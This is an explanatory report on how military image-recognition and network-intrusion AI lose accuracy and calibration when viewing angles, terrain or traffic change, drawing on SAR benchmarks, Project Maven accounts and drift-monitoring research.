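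Much about this test is not public. Defense One does not give the sample size, name the model or the types of sensor, or explain what counted as a wrong answer, which could have been a missed missile, a false alarm or the wrong type of missile. If the program had seen only 20 images and got 5 right, its true accuracy could plausibly have been from about 9% to 49%. Even 49% would be far below the program's confidence, so it was probably overconfident even if the sample was that small. Military Times later wrote that the program scored roughly 25% "in real conditions", but the original report describes only a test.

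The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the public account doesn't show how much of the loss of performance came from the angle. A missile seen from above should still be labeled a missile, so this was at least partly a covariate shift, in which the old labels stay correct. Measuring the effect of the angle alone requires experiments that hold the other conditions constant.

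### Standard and extended conditions in MSTAR

Most of the public experiments use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive to armed forces. In the late 1990s the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory released MSTAR, a set of SAR images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. MSTAR is still the field's usual benchmark, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on SAR target recognition rely on it.

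Two angles describe the radar's view in each image. The depression angle is how steeply the radar points down, from 0° at the horizon to 90° straight below. The azimuth is the side of the vehicle facing the radar, such as the front or the rear.

Under MSTAR's standard operating condition, a model is trained on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and tested on images taken at 15°. Little else differs, and modern networks score about 99%. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, listed the larger changes that extended conditions involve: a wider range of depression angles, articulation (such as a rotated turret), different equipment on the vehicle, partial concealment, and differences between individual vehicles of one type. They also warned that a recogniser which matches images against measured examples is limited to the situations in its reference set,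 and they preferred software that predicts how each vehicle would look in a new situation. The field later moved mostly to deep networks, which learn from examples and so have the same limitation.

The extended-condition tests are easier than the standard one in one respect, because the model chooses among fewer vehicles. High scores on them can therefore look more reassuring than they should. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, found that published methods averaged 98.15% at 30° of depression and 76.32% at 45°. But MSTAR has 30° images of only four of its ten vehicles, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023). Guessing among four vehicles gives 25% accuracy, compared with 10% among ten.

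Accuracy can also drop further when something else changes along with the viewing angle. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) describes a network that was trained on images taken at 17° and scored above 94% on images taken at 30°. It did worst on the T-72, for which the test images showed a tank with a different serial number from the one used in training, in addition to the change in angle.

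### Accuracy by condition on newer data

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a harder benchmark. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. They recorded in two frequency bands and four polarisations, which are combinations of the orientations in which the radar sends and receives waves. They tested ten networks under different splits between training and test data. The table gives results for ConvNeXt, a general-purpose image network first trained on photographs, and for the best network in each row. Guessing at random among the 40 types would score 2.5%.

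| Difference between training and test | ConvNeXt | Best of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Other frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Other polarisations | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression of 30° instead of 15° | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Depression of 45° instead of 15° | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Depression of 60° instead of 15° | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Azimuths outside the 60° range in training | 21.1% | 29.0% |
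| City, factory and woodland instead of open ground | 16.5% | 33.6% |

The amount of training data does not explain this pattern. The networks trained on one polarisation and those trained on one depression angle each had fewer than 25,000 images, but ConvNeXt scored 83% in the polarisation test and 43% across the three steeper angles in the angle test. The change of angle could therefore account for much of the loss in the Air Force's test, even though the sensor changed too. This is only a guess, because the Air Force's two sensors may have differed in more than their frequency band.

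The 96% in the top row is probably too high, because the random split puts nearly identical images of the same vehicle, taken from neighbouring azimuths, into both the training and test sets.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used the same images to measure the effect of depression angle more carefully. Each network trained on 230 images of each vehicle, whether from one angle or several. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away.

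The results behind these averages vary widely. A network trained at 30° scored 71% at 45°, but one trained at 45° scored only 42% at 60°. An operating envelope therefore needs a separate measured result at each angle, because a rule such as "accurate within 15° of the training angle" would be too simple.

### Why a small change of angle can matter

In a SAR image, much of a vehicle's brightness comes from a limited number of strong reflections, often from corners where metal surfaces meet at right angles and send the pulse back towards the antenna. If the vehicle turns a little, one corner may stop reflecting towards the antenna while another starts. In *Exploiting azimuthal variance of scatterers for multiple-look SAR recognition*, Bhanu and Jones (2002) found that these reflections move so much with azimuth that recognition results from slightly different azimuths are independent.

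Viewing a target from several angles can improve recognition, because the looks can correct one another. If three independent looks are each right 80% of the time, at least two of them are right about 90% of the time. An aircraft can easily get these extra looks by circling its target, though it may not be able to do so near enemy air defences.

A small change in depression angle does less harm. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations* (Bhanu and Jones, 1999), found that many bright points in the radar image stayed within one pixel of their old position, and within about 10% of their old strength, after a small change in depression angle or a turn of the turret. The two-degree difference in MSTAR's standard test is therefore mild.

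Larger changes in depression angle also alter the radar shadow, the dark area behind the vehicle that the pulses cannot reach. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle. A vehicle 2.4 metres high casts a shadow of 9.0 metres at 15°, 7.9 metres at 17°, 4.2 metres at 30° and 1.4 metres at 60°. Networks can rely heavily on this shadow. Shaya cites a 2018 experiment in which a network identified 77% of MSTAR vehicles from the shadow alone. A network that has learned long shadows loses much of that information at steep depression angles.

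Changes in viewing angle can also affect object detection in photographs. This is relevant because the Air Force's sensors may not have been radars. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2022) describes an experiment with a standard object detector for photographs. Its average precision at finding a sofa, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied from 0.1 to 1 as the viewing angle changed.

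### Recognising the background instead of the vehicle

A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, which may be the background rather than the vehicle. Shaya tested this by blanking out the middle of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still scored 73%. The score was 63% on the newer images with the vehicles also removed. Researchers have known about the problem in MSTAR since at least 2004, when a comparison with British data showed that several methods relied on ground clutter shared by the training and test images.

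When Shaya blanked out the ground and showed a network only the vehicle, the network scored 98.5% on MSTAR, so the vehicle alone carries enough information for a high score. A network that scores 99% on whole images could be relying mostly on the vehicle, mostly on the ground, or on both.

Networks trained on open ground and tested on cities, factories and woodland scored 22.8% with whole images, but 30.8% when the training and test images showed only the vehicle. The background had helped recognition in the old scenes but was misleading in the new ones. Extra information can therefore make a recogniser worse in a new context, even if it improved every score before release.

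A network can also use the viewing angle itself as a clue. Shaya trained networks on 15° images of 40 vehicles and 60° images of only 30 of them. At 60°, the networks recognised the other ten 9% of the time. Networks trained without any 60° images had managed 22%. The networks seem to have learned that a 60° view meant one of the 30 vehicles they had been shown at that angle. They labelled 89.5% of the images of the other ten as one of those 30, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing.

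This result is worrying for armed forces, which can photograph their own vehicles from every angle but may have only a few views of the enemy's. If the effect carries over from these civilian vehicles, a recogniser would tend to mistake an enemy vehicle at an unfamiliar angle for a friendly one. Overall accuracy might hide the problem, because the network would do well on vehicles it had seen from that angle. In Shaya's experiment it got 69% of those right.

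### Calibration and misplaced confidence

Simpson thought the program's confidence was more worrying than its low accuracy. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Evaluators check this by grouping answers of similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy.

Suppose a recogniser gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 have 95% confidence and 400 have 70%. It is calibrated if 570 of the first group and 280 of the second are right. Now the unit moves, and the recogniser reports the same confidence as before but gets only 300 and 120 right. The first group is overconfident by 45 percentage points and the second by 40. Weighted by the size of each group, the average calibration error is

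0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 40 = 43 percentage points

If the Air Force program's 90% was its average confidence, the corresponding gap was about 65 points.

A program can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. For example, one that reported 25% confidence and was right 25% of the time would be of little use for finding missiles, but its operators would know from the low confidence to ignore it.

Why would a classifier be so confident about images unlike any it has seen? Most classifiers compute a score for each class and then turn the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

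confidence in class i = exp(score of class i) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

The percentages always add up to 100%, so the formula cannot show that an image fits none of the classes. The percentages depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class 94%. If an unusual image produces stronger internal signals that double the scores to 8, 2 and 0, the confidence rises to 99.7%, even though the answer is no more likely to be right. Training pushes a network toward appropriate confidence on its training images but does not directly constrain its confidence on other images.

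Developers can often repair calibration by dividing all the scores by a constant that they choose using labelled images. The correction suits the conditions in which they collected those images. It would have helped the Air Force only if someone already had labelled near-vertical images, which they could also have used to measure the drop in accuracy.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Because a model's confidence is a poor warning, engineers have tried to build a separate one, called out-of-distribution detection. It scores how unusual each input is and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones.

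*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested such a detector on military vehicles. The team, mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on simulated radar images from depression angles of about 15°, with heavy random noise added. Just before a network gives its answer, it reduces the image to a list of 256 numbers. The detector's score is the distance from this list to the nearest list from a set of reference images like those in training. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag about 1% of the reference images. They examined four networks closely.

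| Test images | Share flagged | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at about 14–17° | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, at about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct class exists |

The detector detected the change of angle, but its flags were a poor guide to whether the network would classify an image correctly. It flagged many of the clean simulated images, which the networks classified very well, and fewer of the real images from familiar angles, on which they made more mistakes. At 30°, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection cannot replace measuring accuracy.

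The downside of relying on the flags depends on what operators do with flagged images. The most accurate of the four networks made 172 mistakes on the 1,345 real images from familiar angles. Discarding every flagged image would have avoided 96 of those mistakes, but it would have left the other 76 and lost 336 correct answers. Flagging this many images might be acceptable if an analyst can review all 432, but probably not if the system has seconds to respond to an attack.

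In the same experiment, Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Their accuracy on the real images at 30° ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. The 30° test had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the spread is much too wide for sample size to explain. Two of the networks scored 81% and 82% on real images at 17°, but 68% and 45% at 30°. A certifying authority that saw only the 17° scores would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

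Results on other radar data are mixed. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one (*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, 2025). An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. In *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026), two methods reached AUROCs of 94–99% at detecting car-radar data with missing receiver channels and added noise.

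Predicting which individual answers are wrong is harder. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) compares methods for doing this on radar images of ships and finds that none is consistently best. When the networks moved from one dataset to another, scores based on an image's similarity to typical examples had AUROCs between 35% and 79%, depending on the network and dataset. At the bottom of that range, misclassified images tended to be rated as more typical than correctly classified ones.

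An aircraft's instruments normally measure its position and where its sensor is pointing, so detecting a change of viewing angle does not require a statistical detector. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each new image with the nearest training angle for every vehicle it might show, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This gives each vehicle its own operating envelope. In the Air Force test, comparing the two sensors' positions could have revealed the change before the program analysed any images. The rule does not help with changes that the instruments cannot measure, such as new equipment on a tank.

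### What more data and simulated images have repaired

Training on the missing angles works reasonably well. In Liu and colleagues' random split, networks trained on all four depression angles scored 96%. Even if that figure is inflated, it is far above the 21–63% for networks trained on only one. Adding other angles is not a substitute for training on the missing one. With the number of images fixed, Shaya's networks averaged 58% at 15° from the nearest training angle when they had trained on one angle, and 56% when they had trained on three. At a test angle of 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71%, while one trained on images split between 15° and 30° scored 64%. Much more data at every angle might change the result, but Shaya did not test this.

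Pretraining on large collections of general radar images has helped somewhat. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, scored 39.9% in Liu and colleagues' depression-angle test, against 31.4% for a network of the same design without the pretraining. It still did slightly worse than ConvNeXt. In Shaya's experiments, it also relied more on the background than ConvNeXt did, scoring 79% on MSTAR images with the vehicle removed, although the two networks were equally accurate on whole images.

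For military targets, the missing images may not exist. Defense One notes that armed forces can have plenty of one kind of overhead imagery and very little of any other, and that Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Simulation is attractive because a developer with a 3D model of a vehicle can generate its radar image from any angle.

Early successes with simulated images came under very favourable conditions. Many researchers used SAMPLE, an Air Force dataset that pairs real MSTAR images with simulated copies closely matched to the real vehicles. The images cover only azimuths from 10° to 80°. Some methods trained on the simulated half reached almost 95% on the real half. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable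 setting. The lower figure is more relevant because an army simulating an enemy vehicle would rarely know its exact equipment and position.

Camus and colleagues, funded by the French defence ministry, have since done better without such close matching. They downloaded one ordinary 3D model of each MSTAR vehicle and simulated images of it at every half degree of azimuth. Simulating all 21,600 images took about seven minutes on a single graphics card. During training, they randomly varied the image resolution, noise and background, and added small distortions designed to mislead the network. Networks that had seen no real images then identified about 86% of the real MSTAR vehicles.

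The choice of simulated ground affected accuracy considerably. Radar pulses bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, so the same tank gives a different image on tarmac and on rough soil. Networks scored 78% when Camus and colleagues left these bounces out of the simulation, 79% with perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% with various rough surfaces. A combination of networks trained on all nine rough surfaces reached 87%, and it didn't require guessing in advance which surface was right.

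That result is impressive for a system with no real training images, but networks that train on real MSTAR images get about 99%. It is also weak evidence about large changes of angle, since the simulated images were from 16° to 18° of depression and the real ones from 15°. Rainey and colleagues tested networks trained with simulated images at 30°, with the erratic results described above, but none of their simulated images were from that angle. Simulating the steeper views would take little effort, but neither team measured how much this would improve recognition of real images from those angles.

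The real ground has hardly varied in these tests either. As far as Camus and colleagues know, the MSTAR vehicles all stood in the same field. They tested their method on other surfaces using only simulated images. Networks trained on one type of ground scored about 4 percentage points lower on the others, while networks trained on all nine types did not show this drop. Whether training on varied ground would also prevent the drop on real ground elsewhere is still untested.

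## Project Maven outside the desert

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, used image recognition in the Middle East and Somalia before using it in the Philippines and Ukraine. These moves changed many conditions at once, whereas radar benchmarks change one at a time. Few accuracy figures from the moves are public, and most come from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a history of the programme in 2026.

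### From drone video to an analyst's screen

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017) reported that a team working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's footage. Much of the work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Maven's models search the images for the analysts, marking each object they detect and labeling it with a class and a confidence score.

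The early models treated each video frame as a separate picture. They might detect a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, so the markings flickered. Analysts in Somalia found this distracting and soon stopped using the software, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

At first, detections mostly appeared in whatever program a unit already used to watch its drone video. Many now go to Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines them with satellite images, intercepted signals and other data. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the platform highlights images for an intelligence analyst to review, a decision-maker chooses targets, a unit fires, and analysts examine the damage. A person should therefore see a mistaken detection before anyone acts on it.

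The number of mistakes that person sees depends partly on how much area the model searches. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth was director in 2025 of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition. He told The Cipher Brief that a target typically fills about 0.02% of a satellite image. Each image therefore has room for about 5,000 areas of that size. If a model wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, it would raise five false alarms per image.

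### Falling scores in new terrain

Maven's first algorithms reached the Middle East and Somalia in December 2017. A week after combat trials began, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One. Early results from Somalia sound much worse. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that special operators there disconnected the software, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to prove useful.

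These two figures may not conflict. A detector can find 80% of the vehicles in view even if more than half of the things it marks as vehicles are something else. Neither account explains how correct detections were counted.

In 2018 Project Maven's deputy chief, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, told a conference that an algorithm tailored to one part of the world would not be perfect for another. According to C4ISRNET, he expected to have different algorithms for different regions and to let operators choose one for each mission.

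The size of the drop became public much later, when Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise tanks and recognised little in snow, and earlier training on the Philippines did not help.

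Maven's models also failed to distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off from intact ones, so analysts couldn't use the models to assess battle damage. This problem probably needed a different fix from the one for snow. Snow is a covariate shift, so training on more pictures of snowy tanks should help. But a model trained only to find tanks hasn't been trained to separate working tanks from wrecks, which requires somebody to label wrecks as a separate class.

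### The figures published in 2024

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for Maven appeared in 2024, about two years into the war in Ukraine. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Other accounts give a snow figure below 30%. York's article mainly summarises the New York Times, but it credits these figures to Bloomberg. They come from a magazine article by Manson, who had seen an unclassified demonstration at the 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation that refined Maven Smart System in its exercises.

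The figures show how often soldiers and software correctly identified a tank in several types of imagery. York does not give the number of images, the sensors used, the time soldiers had or the rate of false alarms, or say whether soldiers and software saw the same images. York also gives no score for soldiers identifying tanks in snow. The 54-point gap between 84% and 30% therefore compares soldiers' accuracy in unspecified conditions with the software's accuracy in snow, where people may also find tanks hard to see.

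The 60% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of conditions in the images. If it was an average over all the images and a fifth of them showed snow, accuracy on the rest must have been 67.5%. If half showed snow, it must have been 90%.

These figures are out of date because developers have kept retraining the models, but no newer figures by terrain seem to be public. Official accounts from 2025 focus on speed and use. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that Maven had 20,000 active users and that the delay in running its models had improved by 80% in a year. He called the speed of the models the best measure of how a year had gone. Speed is a poor measure of how accurate a model is on new terrain, because a model can process a snowy image as fast as a desert one and be wrong far more often.

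By then NGA had also accredited one Maven model under a new scheme for checking such software. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". In February 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general completed an independent evaluation of how NGA had integrated Maven, but the public can't read it because the whole report is classified (DoD OIG, 2026).

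*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that by September 2026 every US combatant command used Maven Smart System and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting. US forces also used it in that year's campaign against Iran. A platform that combines many sources of data can be useful even where its image recognition is weak, so this wider use does not show that Maven's image recognition has become accurate in every terrain.

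### Retraining for a region

To adapt a detector to a new region, developers need images from that region and people to label them. Allen reported that Maven's first training sets needed more than 150,000 hand-labelled images and that the team wanted a million, to cover different altitudes, resolutions, viewing angles and densities of objects. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. They labelled inconsistently, and Manson told The Wire China that they sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

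Accounts of how long retraining takes range from one night to three months, partly because they describe different jobs. Fixing a particular mistake is the quickest. In 2018, if Maven's software mistook a palm tree for a person, an analyst could press a "train AI" button on the display to save the frames before and after the error. Labellers corrected them, the developer retrained the model, and a new version could be back in the field in about a day. Floyd said that staff in Africa had retrained an algorithm six times in five days. The 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to match its exercises. In 2025 Whitworth described a separate field tool that could train a new model for a unit in hours or days instead of months.

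Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that in Ukraine, American staff called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms and had them retrained overnight. They collected more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. Detection scores began to recover, though Manson stresses that this took time. Kraus writes that by May 2022, more than two months after the invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. On its busiest day it passed 267. Retraining caused only part of the delay, because the corps had other technical problems to solve.

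The column was also unusually good training material because it had many tanks parked in the open, and it was clear whose they were. If an enemy hid its vehicles, there would be fewer images to train on, and those images would be harder to interpret. A model trained on tanks lined up along a road might still perform poorly on tanks under trees.

Training data covers the first days in a new theatre least well, because many of the necessary pictures of enemy vehicles in that terrain, season and wartime camouflage may not exist until the enemy attacks. Even if labelling and retraining took only one night, the old model would produce the first day's detections, and there would be little time to test the new one before it was used the next day.

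Collecting images in advance can close part of this gap. In 2023 the US military began gathering pictures of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and its algorithms can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still disappointing despite the enormous amount of data. Some drone boats have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

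*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Colonel Drew Cukor, who led Maven until 2021, pushed minimally tested systems into active wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve them and to teach soldiers to use them. Cukor was right that some of the training data can be found only in active wars. But a unit can collect that data before it acts on the software's detections. It can run the software alongside its analysts' own search and compare the results until it has a score for the new terrain.

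### Moving the confidence threshold

An analyst can also adjust the software without retraining it. Each detection has a confidence score, and the analyst sets the lowest score that will appear on the screen. Some operators wanted to see only detections with a confidence of 80% or more, while others might go down to 20% to catch objects a person would normally miss.

Suppose a stretch of footage contains 100 tanks, along with many rocks, sheds and trucks that look a little like tanks.

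| Lowest confidence shown | Tanks found | Tanks missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 15 | 80% |
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| 20% | 95 | 5 | 380 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 20% finds 35 more tanks and adds 365 false alarms, or about ten for each extra tank. If an analyst needs ten seconds to check each alert, the total checking time rises from about 13 minutes to 79. The lower setting makes sense when a missed tank could kill a friendly patrol and there is time to check, but much less sense when a hurried crew might fire on a false alarm, such as a shed with people inside.

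In new terrain, the same threshold can produce different results. If snow lowers the scores of real tanks, an 80% threshold might find only 20 of the 100. The analyst could lower the threshold to recover some of the rest, but the model would still be worse at telling tanks from rocks, so each recovered tank would probably bring more false alarms than before. A score of 80% may also no longer mean an 80% chance that the object is a tank, because calibration can fail when the context changes.

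Analysts can see the software's false alarms but not the tanks it misses, because a screen with no alerts looks the same whether a valley is empty or full of tanks that the model cannot recognise. They can use the "train AI" button only to report errors that somebody has noticed. Corrections from the field may therefore do more to reduce false alarms, such as those caused by palm trees, than to help the software find the tanks it misses.

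### Can analysts compensate?

One could argue that the model's accuracy matters little because people check its detections. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, supports this view philosophically by arguing that nothing is reliable in general, only for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but a trained marine who regularly clears out the sand may still get better results in the desert than a novice would in a laboratory. On this view, a detector that does badly in snow could be part of a reliable team if its analysts know about the weakness and work around it.

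Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, also wants commanders to judge the whole system of people and machines. Pfaff asks whether that system "fits" its environment, meaning that it notices what matters, explains it sensibly and revises its picture as conditions change. The argument is mainly about planning and prediction software. Pfaff considers the ordinary standard of reliability adequate for models that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle verify an identification and have a faulty model retrained. This exception still depends on operators having the means to check identifications.

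Experience with Maven gives the team view some support. The operators in Somalia disconnected a detector that worked badly. Later, during a live raid there, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

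How much the people can compensate depends on how they divide the work. We can illustrate this roughly by treating the 2024 figures as chances of finding a tank, and assuming that soldiers do equally well in snow and that people and software make mistakes independently.

| Division of work | Usual conditions (software finds 60%) | Snow (software finds 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers search alone | 84% | 84% |
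| Soldiers check only what the software flags | 50% | 25% |
| Soldiers and software both search everything | 94% | 89% |

If soldiers look only at the flagged images, the team of soldiers and software finds fewer tanks than the software alone, and both scores halve in snow. If the soldiers also search for themselves, the team's score drops only five points in snow. But Maven was supposed to spare them from searching everything. Its supporters can fairly reply that the software covers far more ground than people could, so a team that finds half the tanks in a whole province may be more useful than one that finds 84% in a single valley. That is a good reason to use Maven to find more targets, but it is not evidence that analysts can make up for what the model misses.

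Checking the flagged images takes time as well. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. The 18th Airborne Corps has run a targeting cell of about 20 people. If everyone in such a cell worked 24 hours a day, the cell could spend almost five hours of one person's time on each of 100 daily targets, but less than six minutes on each of 5,000. Kraus quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession.

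A check also adds little if it relies on the same evidence, because an analyst who looks again at a blurred image may make the same mistake as the model. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that a positive identification should rest on several overlapping sources. These matter even when the model identifies an object correctly, since detecting a vehicle does not show whether the people inside are a threat. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

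Finally, analysts have to know that the context has changed. Snow is easy to notice, but a new type of vehicle or a slightly different camera may not be. Pfaff warns that attention fades when people mostly monitor displays, and that a generally reliable system can be more dangerous than a faulty one because it gives them less reason to stay alert. A unit that learned to trust Maven in the desert could keep trusting it in a place where the software finds only a third as many tanks.

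Analysts can estimate how often the software misses tanks by searching a random sample of the footage in which it flagged nothing. If they search 200 such clips and find tanks in ten, the model is missing tanks in roughly 5% of unflagged clips. This search would take time away from checking alerts, and that time is hardest to spare in the first days of a war, when analysts know least about how much the model is missing.

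## Network intrusion detection as traffic and attacks change

A change of context is harder to notice on a computer network than in Maven's images, where analysts could see snow, because network data consist of millions of records that nobody reads in full. A network intrusion detector is software that examines these records for signs of an attack. Older detectors compare traffic with signatures, written descriptions of known attacks. Machine-learning detectors are either classifiers, which learn from connections labelled harmless or hostile, or anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag anything that differs from it. *SAFE-NID* (Matejek, Gehani and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors from the US Army Cyber Institute and a Defense Department laboratory, describes a detector that monitors traffic packet by packet in real time.

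Harmless traffic changes when people install new software or a headquarters moves, and hostile traffic changes when attackers switch tools, sometimes to avoid detection. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers had AI agents test malicious code against different security products.

### How quickly training data go out of date

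*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study the US Air Force requested from RAND, includes a volume by Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) on two common tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. The volume concludes that the datasets for both tasks suffer from distribution shift, which can significantly limit how well AI performs them. The age of the training data matters as well as its quality.

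RAND recommends that the developers of any AI-based security system run segmentation tests, in which they divide a dataset by date, train a model on an early segment and test it on later ones. From the resulting decay rate, they can estimate the system's shelf life, which is the time before it needs complete retraining. For example, a hypothetical detector trained on January's traffic scores 96% on other January traffic, 94% on February's, 92% on March's and 90% on April's. It loses two percentage points a month, so if the requirement is 88%, its shelf life is about four months.

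That estimate assumes the decline will continue at the same rate. This is reasonable for the slow turnover of ordinary software, but much less so for attacks, since one new tool could make a detector obsolete in a day. Testers should repeat the exercise from several starting months to see how much the rate varies. They should also keep the data in date order, because shuffling the whole year before splitting it would put attacks that had not yet appeared in January into the training set and make the score too high.

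*Beware Steep Decline*, the security company Elastic's account of its own malware model, shows how to set up such a test. Elastic trained nine versions of the model, one for each month from March to November 2017. It trained each version on all the files seen up to that month and tested it separately on the files from each later month. The design is realistic because a company would normally keep its old data when it updates a model. But the later versions have more data as well as newer data, so testers would have to hold the number of files fixed to separate the two effects when comparing versions.

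RAND also points out that if only recent data are useful, developers have less to train on, which limits how good the model can become. Suppose a network yields 200 labelled attacks a month, and attacks more than six months old no longer resemble new ones closely enough to help. The developers will never have more than 1,200 useful examples, however long they collect data.

Detection also got worse over time on a benchmark for anomaly detectors that Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) built from ten years of traffic in the Kyoto-2006+ dataset. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, accuracy fell as the gap between the training and test dates grew. Accuracy also fell on inputs the researchers had altered to mislead the detector. Retraining on all the data up to a later date reduced this loss of robustness but did not eliminate it.

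A detector's overall score can hide much worse performance on rare attacks. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a detector finds most attacks and raises few false alarms. Without adaptation, the overall score was 0.60, but the scores on three rare types of attack in one widely used dataset were 0.001, 0.04 and 0.00, so the detector was almost useless against them. The researchers then chose the most informative new examples for people to label, and used a generative model to produce more examples like them. The overall score rose to 0.86, and the scores on the three rare attacks rose to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.71. This is a large improvement for a modest amount of labelling, but a detector that scores 0.30 on an attack would still protect a network poorly against it.

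Even recent data can come from the wrong context. Developers often collect examples of malware by running suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that performance on people's real computers was only about 20% in one scenario and 50% in another. Better training techniques brought relative gains of 5–30%. The study describes training on data from real computers as more promising.

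### Drift monitoring step by step

Segmentation tests use past data, so they can't show whether this week's traffic is still like the training data. Drift monitoring is meant to check this while the system is in use. Unlike out-of-distribution detection, which judges one input at a time, it compares batches of inputs, so it can detect a change in the mix of traffic even when no single connection looks unusual.

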